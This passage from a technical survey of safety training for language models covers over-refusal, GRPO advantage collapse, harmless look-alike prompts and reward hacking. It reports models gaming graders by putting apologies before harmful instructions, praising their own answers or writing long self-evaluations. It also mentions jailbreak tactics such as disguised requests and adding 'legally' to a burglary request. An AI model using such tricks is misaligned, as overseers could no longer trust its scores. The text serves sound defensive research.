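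With this variant, a refusal of the Python question scores about 0.7, while an answer with a risk score of 0.02 scores 0.98, which is the right order. But an accurate summary of a murder trial could easily have a risk score above 0.3, and then refusing to write it would still score higher.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained without the penalty refused 36.1% of XSTest's safe prompts, and one trained with it refused 32.0%. The share of unsafe prompts refused barely changed, from 92.7% to 92.0%. Kim and colleagues call the improvement modest and describe balancing helpfulness and safety as the main problem left to solve.

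One possible reason is that 0.3 is too small. If complying with a harmful request scores 0.1 and refusing it scores 1, then *a* is 0.9, while *c* is 0.28. The model then scores better by refusing all the prompts it can't tell apart once 24% of them are harmful. The guard-model reward in *Self-ReSET* gives 1 for a safe answer to a benign prompt and 0 for a refusal, which in effect sets the penalty at 1 and raises that threshold to 50%.

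The model's starting point may matter as much. In a separate experiment on a different model, Kim and colleagues found that SFT on data containing only refusals made it refuse 98% of XSTest's safe prompts. At that rate, only about 8% of groups of four rollouts would contain at least one answer. In the other groups, all four rollouts would receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group average would cancel it.

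### Rewarding good answers to harmless prompts

A penalty discourages refusals but doesn't distinguish a good answer from a useless one. AlphaAlign's helpfulness bonus does, and rewarding helpfulness also seems to reduce over-refusal. When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness reward model's score from the safety prompts and kept only the rules, over-refusal rose slightly, even though the rules already penalised refusing.

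*SAVeR²* goes further with its mirrored rewards for benign prompts:

*R*<sub>or</sub> = *R*<sub>sr</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>c</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>u</sub>

The three scores are for the reasoning, consistency, and a correct and helpful answer. Consistency is stricter here than on harmful prompts, since the reasoning must support answering and the model must then answer. A model that wrongly calls the Python question violent and then refuses it earns no credit for consistency, even though its reasoning and response agree.

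The table compares versions of SAVeR² trained with and without these benign prompts and rewards. The safety figure is an average over two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | FalseReject refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 51.7% |
| SAVeR² without benign rewards | 42% | 36% | 65% | 99.0% |
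| SAVeR² with benign rewards | 10% | 18% | 39% | 96.1% |

The mirrored rewards cut average over-refusal from 47.7% to 22.3% but raised the share of unsafe responses from about 1% to 4%. That is a good tradeoff for most chatbots, though the model still refused far more harmless requests than it had before safety training. It did worst on FalseReject, even though its benign training prompts came from the same collection.

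This reward does not separately score whether the answer is harmful. Like AlphaAlign's reward, it can therefore teach the model to comply with a harmful request mislabelled as benign.

### Taking the lower of two scores

Chen and colleagues' reward for benign prompts keeps a check on safety. A reward model gives each response a score for safety (*r*<sub>s</sub>), utility (*r*<sub>u</sub>) and honesty (*r*<sub>o</sub>), taking both the reasoning and the answer into account. The reward is then:

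- harmful prompt: *R* = *F* × *r*<sub>s</sub>
- benign prompt: *R* = *F* × min(*r*<sub>s</sub>, (*r*<sub>s</sub> + *r*<sub>u</sub> + *r*<sub>o</sub>)/3)

*F* is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

Here is how the benign rule would treat three responses to the Python question. The scores are invented.

| Response | Safety | Utility | Honesty | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
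| Explains how to stop the process | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refuses | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Explains it, then adds code to crash other people's servers | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The refusal would have won on safety alone, and the response with the malicious code would have beaten it on the average alone. Taking the lower of the two scores puts all three responses in the right order, because a refusal loses points for being useless and usefulness can't raise a response above its safety score.

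The rule still gives a refusal more than half a point, since two of the three scores have little to do with whether the model helped. This becomes a problem when words like "kill" wrongly lower the reward model's safety score for a good answer. If the correct explanation got a safety score of only 0.50, its reward would be 0.50, less than the refusal's. Before using this rule, a developer should check how the reward model scores good answers to look-alikes, where its safety scores are most likely to be wrong.

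### Limiting drift on harmless prompts

A different approach is to leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts as it was. If the model answered the Python question before safety training, the developer can penalise any change in how it responds to that question. For benign prompts, Chen and colleagues subtract an extra term from the quantity that training maximises:

λ<sub>b</sub> × *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>base</sub>)

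Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>base</sub> is the model before safety training, and λ<sub>b</sub>, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

As a simplified example, suppose the model can only answer or refuse, and the original model refused the Python question 2% of the time. If safety training raises this to 5%, the divergence is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.98), or about 0.02. If training raises the rate to 40%, the divergence is about 0.90. The penalty therefore has little effect on small shifts but strongly limits large ones.

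Ordinary GRPO usually applies a similar penalty to every prompt, which also limits the changes safety training is meant to make. Chen and colleagues keep that general penalty and add the one for harmless prompts, so the model can change more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

The reward rule and the drift limit were tested separately on Qwen3-8B, with the rest of the method in place. Reasoning accuracy is an average over four mathematics and science benchmarks.

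| Benign reward rule | Drift limit | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.8% | 80.0% |
| Yes | No | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 80.6% |

Either measure alone roughly halved over-refusal. Using both cut the number of refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts from 36 to 3. Reasoning also improved slightly.

The drop is less impressive because the two measures mainly undid over-refusal that the rest of Chen and colleagues' method had caused. Qwen3-8B refused only 0.4% of these prompts before safety training and 2.0% after plain GRPO, so most of the 14.4% came from other parts of the method. One part, training the model to copy written safe responses to harmful prompts, raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model provides stronger evidence for the full method. It refused 0.4% of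 the safe prompts after training with the full method, compared with 25.6% after plain GRPO.

How well a drift limit works depends on the reference model. Anchoring a new model to Llama 2's overcautious chat model, for example, would preserve that model's needless refusals. *InvThink* may have had this problem. Its drift penalty keeps the model close to its state just after SFT on safety data, so if the model refused too much at that point, the penalty would have made that harder to correct.

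### Scoring the answer instead of the decision to refuse

All the rewards so far depend on someone first deciding whether the prompt is harmful. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies helpfulness by safety, which requires no such label and also changes the penalty for a needless refusal.

The next table applies four rewards to the Python question, using the invented scores above and treating utility as helpfulness. The middle column shows what happens if the safety scorer reacts to the word "kill" and gives the correct answer only 0.50.

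| Reward | Correct answer, safety 0.92 | Same answer, safety 0.50 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Safety, minus 0.3 for refusing | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Lower of safety and average | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Helpfulness × safety | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Only the product still gives the answer a higher reward than a refusal when the safety score is badly wrong. With these numbers, a refusal would get the higher reward only if the answer's safety score fell below about 0.11.

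The same property is a weakness on harmful prompts. Suppose a partly sanitised recipe for a poison scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The product is 0.18 for the recipe and only 0.1 for the refusal. Chen and colleagues' rule for harmful prompts would give the recipe 0.2 and the refusal 1. The product works as intended if the model also produces refusals that offer real help, such as a poison-control number for someone worried about an accident, because one of those might score 0.6. If the model's only safe response is a stock apology, the developer would probably need to teach it to offer alternatives with written examples first, or keep using labels for the clearly harmful prompts.

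### Why refusals spread

Choosing good look-alikes requires some idea of why a model that learns to refuse murder requests also starts refusing questions about Python. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain it through the way training on one prompt affects the response to another. If the model trains on a prompt *x* with a response *y*, the change in the probability of *y* for a different prompt *x*′ is roughly proportional to a similarity between the two:

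Δ*P*(*y* | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

*K* measures how much the same parameter changes affect the model's outputs on both prompts. If *K* is high, training the model to refuse *x* also trains it to refuse *x*′.

Lu and colleagues estimated *K* for small samples of harmful prompts, harmless look-alikes and ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and remained so throughout SFT, and refusals of both rose together. Early in training, the probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10%.

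Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, examine which parts of a harmful prompt lead a model to refuse harmless requests. One of their examples asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The deception is harmful, but the prompt also contains harmless phrases, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". A model trained to refuse the whole request may learn to associate these phrases with refusing. Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

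To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt, then rewrite the prompt to keep those events but remove the harm. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it.

They then fine-tuned an uncensored Llama 3 model on the original harmful prompts paired with refusals. This raised its refusal rate on the rewritten prompts from 3.6% to 100%. Adding ordinary harmless examples to the training, and giving them most of the weight, only reduced this to 71%. The model refused only 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped several details, which fits the idea that refusals spread most to the prompts most similar to the harmful ones.

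### Choosing the look-alikes

This suggests rewriting the harmful prompts already in the training set into harmless look-alikes. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of their rewritten prompts with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, as sources of harmless training data. The figures below come from reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward.

| Harmless training data | Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | Look-alikes refused (JailbreakBench) | Hard look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | Attack success rate (SORRY-Bench) |
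|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 5.0% | 10% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Alpaca | 6.7% | 67% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Rewritten harmful prompts | 4.4% | 18% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

With Alpaca, the model seemed fine on ordinary requests but refused almost every harmless request that closely resembled a harmful one. A developer who tested it only on everyday questions would have missed the problem. The rewritten prompts greatly reduced these refusals with far less data but roughly tripled the attack success rate.

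The true cost in safety may be smaller, because Xue and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases to decide which attacks had succeeded.

The rewrites need to stay close to the originals. In an SFT version of the experiment, a model trained on close rewrites refused 21% of ordinary requests, while one trained on paraphrases that could drop one detail refused 55%, close to the 57% with Alpaca. The model trained on paraphrases was also somewhat more resistant to attacks, so part of the close rewrites' effect is the same trade-off that Mu and colleagues found with prompt ratios.

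Adding look-alikes from another dataset seems to help less. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 safe prompts to an SFT dataset of about 21,000 examples and tested three models. The share of these prompts that the models answered rose from 73% to 75%, from 66% to 74% and from 79% to 84%, although the models had trained on them. Results on four other over-refusal tests were mixed. The experiment isn't directly comparable with Xue and colleagues', because the XSTest prompts were only about 1% of the training data, while the rewrites were the only harmless examples in Xue and colleagues' training. The look-alikes may have helped less because they were too few as well as too different.

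Lu and colleagues got much better results by using the look-alikes in a separate stage before safety training. In this stage, the model learns to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently in one of its middle layers, which lowers *K* between them. After the usual SFT, the three models answered 71% to 85% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, compared with 34% to 72% without the extra stage, and were about as safe or safer. For the two larger models, however, an automatic judge preferred the responses of the version without the extra stage slightly more often. The experiment used SFT for the safety training, but the method would also allow reinforcement learning after the extra stage.

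Rewritten prompts can also teach the model a shortcut. If the harmless version of the filing-cabinet request always includes "legally and securely" and the harmful one never does, the model can learn to answer whenever a prompt contains a reassuring word. An attacker could then get help with a burglary by adding "legally" to the request. Developers can guard against this by putting the same reassurances in some of the harmful prompts and leaving them out of some of the harmless ones, so that the model has to use the rest of the prompt.

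## Failures during reinforcement learning and their remedies

A model can learn very little even when the prompts and reward are good. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt, and on the requests the model handles worst, every rollout may get the same reward. Scores can also rise steadily while the model learns to satisfy the verifier without following the policy behind it.

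### When every rollout gets the same score

In a group of *G* rollouts, GRPO gives rollout *i* the advantage

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + ε)

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the rollout's reward, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a response to a harmful request earns a reward of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. If one of eight rollouts is safe, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the safe rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The model can therefore learn from a single safe response. But if all eight are unsafe, every advantage is zero, just as it is when all eight are safe, so the reward does nothing to correct a model that always complies.

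How often this happens depends on how often the model is safe. Let *p* be the probability that a rollout is safe, and suppose the rollouts are independent. All *G* are safe with probability *p*<sup>*G*</sup>, and all are unsafe with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>. The chance that the group contains both kinds is what remains:

*P*<sub>mix</sub> = 1 − *p*<sup>*G*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>

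| How often the model is safe | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% |

Larger groups help, but going from eight rollouts to 32 quadruples the compute needed for sampling, and at a 2% rate, more than half of the groups would still provide no learning signal.

When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a reward of 0 or 1, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. If a model were equally likely to respond safely to every prompt, this would mean that only 8% of its responses were safe. More likely, it nearly always complied with some prompts and nearly always refused others. Chen and colleagues argue that post-training makes behaviour consistent in this way. Reasoning traces for the same prompt may differ in wording, but they are usually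 either all safe or all unsafe.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28% to 45% of training batches in mathematics gave no learning signal, while the loss and accuracy curves looked normal. They propose logging the advantage collapse rate, the share of response groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of practically zero. This takes almost no extra computation, because GRPO already calculates the standard deviation. Across 245 training configurations, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. In safety training, the developer should count groups that are all successes separately from groups that are all failures, because the rate would otherwise treat eight refusals of a bomb request the same as eight bomb recipes.

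Graded scores can hide the failure without fixing it. Suppose four harmful answers get safety scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14. The last has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a perfect refusal would get in a group scored 0, 0, 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a safe answer and a very slightly less harmful one. The collapse rate would be zero, but the model would be learning to give the fourth answer, which is still harmful.

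### Why unsafe answers grew more varied

On the hardest prompts, Chen and colleagues found that the share of unsafe responses stayed high throughout training, while the meanings of those responses became more diverse.

Their explanation involves two other terms in the training objective. One is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, with weight λ<sub>KL</sub>. The other is an entropy bonus, with weight λ<sub>H</sub>, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many different responses. When every advantage is zero, only these two terms still affect the model. If all the responses it is likely to produce are unsafe, the best it can do is to follow

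π\*(*y*) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)<sup>α</sup>, where α = λ<sub>KL</sub> / (λ<sub>KL</sub> + λ<sub>H</sub>)

Here π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the reference model's probability of response *y*. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is ½. Suppose the reference model gives one harmful answer 80% of the time and another 20%. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.89 and 0.45, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 67% and 33%. The rarer answer has become more common even though its reward was no higher.

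This explanation applies only when the objective includes an entropy bonus. Without one, α is 1 and the probabilities do not change. The objective in *SAVeR²*, for example, has a drift penalty but no entropy bonus, so there is no reason to expect the same effect there. The missing safety signal is a problem with or without the bonus.

### Giving the model a safe answer to learn from

When a group's rewards are all the same, He and colleagues add made-up rewards that are used only to calculate the mean and standard deviation. Adding a single reward of 0.1 to eight zeros gives each real rollout an advantage of about −0.35. The method raised accuracy in mathematics by four to six percentage points. In safety training, however, if all eight answers were harmful, it would make them less likely without making any particular safe answer more likely, and some of the lost probability could go to other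 harmful answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test this method, but three other general-purpose remedies for collapsed advantages made their model no safer than plain GRPO did.

A more direct remedy is to train the model on some safe answers before RL begins. *SAVeR²* fine-tuned its models on a stronger reasoning model's responses to 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 33% to 89% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 52% to 57% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Even a small improvement can help if it comes on prompts that rarely get safe responses. If the safe share on a prompt rises from 2% to 10%, the chance rises from 15% to 57% that a group of eight responses will include both safe and unsafe ones, and RL can then raise the share further.

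Safe examples can also stay in the objective throughout RL. For each harmful prompt *q*, Chen and colleagues supply a written safe response *y*\* of *T* tokens, including its reasoning, and maximise

*J*<sub>GRPO</sub> + λ × (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log π(*y*\*<sub>*t*</sub> | *q*, *y*\*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>)

The added term is ordinary SFT. It doesn't depend on the model's own rollouts, so it still works when all eight are harmful.

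In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, adding these references raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. The references can't account for all of this rise, because a run without them, but with the team's measures for harmless prompts, also reached 50%. The average error in the safety tests is better evidence for the references, at 4.7% for that run and 1.9% for the full method. These averages call for some caution, though, because one ablation run is listed with an average of 2.4% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%. Over-refusal makes up a quarter of the average in the main results, so that rate alone would contribute 3.6 points.

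Chen and colleagues also discard the least informative rollouts. They pair the highest-advantage rollout with the lowest, then the next highest with the next lowest, and keep the three-quarters of pairs with the widest gaps. In a group of eight, this drops the middle two. Without this step, the average error rose from 1.9% to 5.4%, but keeping only a quarter of the pairs generally made results worse. Filtering strengthens a contrast that already exists, so it can't replace the references when every rollout is harmful.

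### Choosing prompts of middling difficulty

Developers can instead avoid prompts that are unlikely to produce mixed groups. After its supervised start, the *SAVeR²* team samples several responses to each candidate prompt and defines the prompt's difficulty, *d*, as 1 minus their average reward. It discards the easiest tenth of the prompts and draws from the rest with probability proportional to

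*w* = exp(−(*d* − *d*\*)² / (2*s*²))

By default, *d*\* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. If *d*\* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, a prompt of difficulty 0.9 has a weight of 0.14, so it is about a seventh as likely to enter the training set as one of difficulty 0.5. Training on the selected prompts converged steadily, while training on randomly chosen ones never did.

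Filtering prompts by difficulty favours requests the model already handles safely some of the time. Few of the requests it almost always gets wrong enter the training set, though these may be the most important. Difficulty is also measured before RL starts, so a prompt that was moderately hard then may be easy 50 steps later.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang and colleagues deal with changing difficulty by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates the model only on groups with at least two different rewards. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from a prompt when all eight rollouts are harmful. Their main idea is to change where the rollouts start. A guard model checks the reasoning token by token and marks where it turns unsafe. The reasoning up to that point is stored, and the model later continues from there and is rewarded for a safe final answer. The model therefore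 practises recovering from its own current mistakes. Prompts that it normally handles well also become harder, which should produce some groups with different rewards again.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 70.5% with DAPO alone to 91.3%. On H-CoT, an attack that gradually works a harmful purpose into harmless reasoning, the share rose from 3.0% to 23.5%, though the attack still succeeded about three times out of four.

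### Making occasional refusals reliable

RL can also leave a model that refuses only some of the time. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to disguise harmful requests and another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse them. The training prompts were about 800 disguised requests the Llama model had answered and about 800 direct requests it already refused. Complying earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned between 0.55 and 1, depending on the quality of the refusal.

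After RL, the model refused 48% of the disguised requests, up from none. It had probably refused a few during sampling. At a refusal rate of 2%, about one in nine of the team's groups of six samples would contain a refusal, and that refusal would have a large advantage.

The researchers then sampled many responses to each disguised request from the RL-trained model, using settings that made the sampling more random, and kept the best refusal. If there was none, another model wrote one. They mixed these refusals in equal parts with refusals of direct requests and helpful answers to ordinary questions. A final round of SFT on this mix taught the model to refuse the disguised requests consistently.

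The average harmfulness score fell by 43% across five kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. However, the model answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, and just 8% of those that use violent words in a safe context such as a game, though it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10. The RL stage had used no harmless prompts and the SFT stage only ordinary ones, so neither taught the model to answer harmless requests that look like the disguised attacks.

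### Keeping safety updates from harming reasoning

Researchers call this kind of loss in reasoning or other skills the safety tax. *SAVeR²* tries to prevent it by training on safety prompts and reasoning problems together and correcting the safety update whenever the two conflict.

A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve an objective fastest. Let *g*<sub>s</sub> be the gradient for safety and *g*<sub>r</sub> the gradient for reasoning. Their dot product, *g*<sub>s</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub>, is negative if a small step towards safety would make reasoning worse. The corrected safety gradient is

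*g̃*<sub>s</sub> = *g*<sub>s</sub> − [min(0, *g*<sub>s</sub> · *g*<sub>r</sub>) / ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖²] *g*<sub>r</sub>

If the dot product is zero or positive, the formula leaves *g*<sub>s</sub> unchanged. Otherwise, it removes the part of *g*<sub>s</sub> that points against *g*<sub>r</sub>, which is the smallest change that resolves the conflict.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (1, −1) and a reasoning gradient of (0, 1). Safety would improve if the first parameter rose and the second fell, but reasoning would improve if the second rose. The dot product is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖² is 1. The corrected gradient is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), which keeps the change to the first parameter and removes the change to the second that would hurt reasoning. With a safety gradient of (0.1, −1), the result would be (0.1, 0), and almost all of the safety update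 would be lost.

The guarantee is only first-order, meaning that it treats the reasoning objective as a straight slope. Suppose reasoning performance is actually *y* − 5*x*², where *x* and *y* are the two parameters and both start at 0. The gradient there is (0, 1), as before, so the correction permits a step in the direction (1, 0). But moving *x* to 0.1 lowers performance by 0.05. A step a tenth as long would lower it by only 0.0005, which is why small learning rates help. Over a whole run, the team proves that the loss in reasoning is at most

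(*L*/2) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> η<sub>*t*</sub>² ‖*g̃*<sub>s</sub> + β*g*<sub>r</sub>‖²

where η<sub>*t*</sub> is the learning rate at step *t*, β is the weight on reasoning, and *L* limits how sharply the reasoning objective can curve. Nothing in the proof makes this sum small, so the claim that the correction eliminates the safety tax goes too far.

The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, but common optimisers rescale each parameter's update, which can reintroduce a conflict. In practice, each gradient is only an estimate from a small batch and covers only the skills that the batch tests. To preserve more of the safety update, the team keeps the reasoning problems that conflict with it least, which may leave the most vulnerable skills unprotected.

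The correction appears to be a useful but incomplete remedy. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.1% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, compared with 90.6% without it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model scored 33.7% with the correction and 32.5% without. It had scored 39.8% before safety training, so even with the correction it solved about ten fewer of the test's 166 problems.

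### When the score rises but the behaviour doesn't improve

A model can also learn the wrong behaviour quickly. In reward hacking, it raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, such as by putting a listed apology in front of harmful instructions. In safety training, reward hacking can also produce poor refusals. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports that GRPO did poorly on safety with a learned reward model, which is consistent with the model exploiting the reward model's weaknesses and falling back on degenerate refusals. Adding preference data from outside the model's own rollouts reduced the problem.

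Reward hacking is difficult to study because researchers rarely know the true quality of a response. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by deliberately adding a known flaw to the reward. They trained a small model with GRPO on instruction-following and medical questions, using a grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. They could then track the grader's score separately from the combined reward used in training.

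The model exploited the flaw in six of eight runs. The training score kept rising while the original score levelled off or fell, and the irrelevant feature spread through the highest-scoring responses. This began at step 68 in the earliest case and step 478 in the latest. The instruction-following runs suggest that this depended on how common the feature was in good responses relative to bad ones during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means it was more common in the good responses.

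| Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Reinforcing good responses also reinforces the features that already appear in them, so the model learns to use those features sooner. Stock refusal phrases should be especially easy to learn this way because genuine refusals contain so many of them.

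A second judge doesn't always reveal the damage from reward hacking. The model that learned to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, the matching medical test, down from 42.8 before training. A model trained without the flaw scored 47.4. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, some of the hacked models' scores barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge there rewarded the same tricks.

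Developers of safety rewards don't have an untouched original score, but they can approximate one with a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading responses throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger one, and reports that models learned to satisfy the first without writing better responses. It proposes ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each step, with the same ones ignored for every response to a prompt, so that no single loophole always raises the score. In safety training, the developer should probably exempt the criterion for disallowed content, since dropping it would let harmful answers score well for that step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faulty criteria before RL. Developers can also add criteria that penalise known tricks, as did an earlier team cited in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*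 (2026) after its models began writing long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier.

*SAVeR²* reports that responses grew slightly longer during training and interprets this as evidence of fuller safety reasoning. But longer responses are also a well-known way to get a higher score from a language-model judge. Length alone can't distinguish these explanations, so someone has to read the responses.

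### What to watch during a run

- **All-unsafe groups, by type of request.** If the share stays high for one type, the model needs written examples of safe answers to it, not more RL steps.
- **The training score beside a second opinion.** Regularly score a fixed set of prompts with a different grader, and label some of the responses by hand. A widening gap is the clearest sign of reward hacking.
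- **The highest-scoring responses.** Look for phrases, layouts or self-praise that are becoming more common. Hacking can begin before step 100, so the first check should come well before then.
- **Refusals of harmless look-alikes.** Ordinary requests aren't enough, as the *CHASE* results show.
- **Skills outside the training mix.** If every reasoning problem in training is mathematical, test programming and general conversation too.

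## Supervised fine-tuning on written safety reasoning

Written examples can teach a model to refuse even when all its own rollouts comply, and some developers use them for all their safety training.

### How to make a training example

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect harmful prompts and some harmless ones.
2. Give each prompt to a teacher model, together with the relevant safety rules.
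3. Have the teacher write its reasoning and then an answer.
4. Discard any response that a guard model or grader rejects.
5. Remove the rules, and train the student model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone.

Here is an invented example.

| Part | Text | Role in training the student |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Do not help anyone locate a private person who may not want to be found. Suggest lawful alternatives. | Removed |
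| Prompt | My ex-wife has moved and blocked my number. How can I find her new address? | Input |
| Reasoning | She has moved and cut off contact, so she probably doesn't want him to know where she lives, and finding her could put her in danger. I shouldn't help with that. He may still have a good reason to reach her, such as custody of their children, and a court can deal with that without giving him the address. | Text to reproduce |
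| Answer | I can't help you find her address. If you need to reach her about your children or legal papers, a solicitor or the court can advise you. | Text to reproduce |

The teacher wrote this text with the rule in its prompt, but the student has to produce the same text without the rule, so it has to encode the rule in its parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes most methods of this kind as training a model to respond as if a safety prompt were present when it isn't.

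### Learning from another model

The main methods differ in who writes the reasoning, what instructions the writer gets and how strict the filter is. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write five responses to each of 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts, without giving it any written rules. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which gave them 40,000 examples.

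This filter favours prompts that the teacher already handles well. If the teacher responds safely to a prompt 80% of the time, all five responses will be safe about 33% of the time. If it responds safely half the time, all five will be safe only about 3% of the time. The filter is therefore most likely to remove the hardest prompts, which the student most needs to practise.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller dataset with a stricter filter. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each one using the written policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored every response for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses scored 10 out of 10 on all three, and the team removed examples from the most common sources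 and categories until 1,000 remained.

The small dataset worked better than the large one. A 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 93.3% of the time after training on STAR-1 and 70.6% after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples, compared with 45.4% before training on either dataset. The strict filter accounts for part of the difference, because training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples with lower scores raised the rate to only 83.9%.

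The written reasoning in the training examples also improves safety, but only for some student models. When Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept the answers, the average share of safe responses from three reasoning models fell from 92.7% to 74.3%. For three ordinary chat models, which answer without a reasoning trace, the average share rose from 93.1% to 96.7%. Developers should probably match the examples to the way the student model normally responds.

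Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced another recipe, Safety Chain-of-Thought (SCoT), which focuses on disguised requests and can extend any existing set of refusal examples. They first rewrite the harmful questions as harder jailbreaks. They then add a written analysis of the user's intent and the applicable safety rules, for both harmful and harmless questions, and fine-tune the model on the result.

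### Learning from its own writing

In two recipes from January 2026, the student model writes its own training examples. Both assume that the student can reason about safety when prompted, and use fine-tuning to make it do so by default.

*ThinkSafe* reuses SafeChain's prompts. Before each harmful prompt, it adds an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The student answers the harmless prompts without any instruction. Llama Guard filters the responses, and the student trains on those that remain, with the instruction removed.

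Qwen3-8B became no safer when the team left out the instruction and applied SafeChain's five-response filter to the student's own writing. Its average error rate, counting both harmful responses and over-refusals, rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after it. With the instruction, the rate fell to 4.5%.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, also make the student correct its own bad reasoning. They give it five safety rules, along with general rules on helpfulness because the safety rules alone made it refuse too much. They then start its response with reasoning it wrote without the rules, which may lead to a harmful answer. If the student fails to recover, it gets a hint that the request is harmful and tries again. The loss excludes the flawed opening, so the student learns only the correction. The fine-tuned model then writes the data for another round.

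The results on six jailbreak tests separate the effect of the rules from the effect of practising recovery. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 responded safely 21.9% of the time before fine-tuning, and 84.4% of the time with the rules in its prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on responses written with the rules, it responded safely 81.1% of the time without them in its prompt, so it had learned most of their effect. The full method, which adds recovery practice, raised the rate to 93.6%.

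| Recipe | Who writes the reasoning | Instructions to the writer | Size | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | A 70-billion-parameter teacher | None | 40,000 examples | Llama Guard must accept all five responses |
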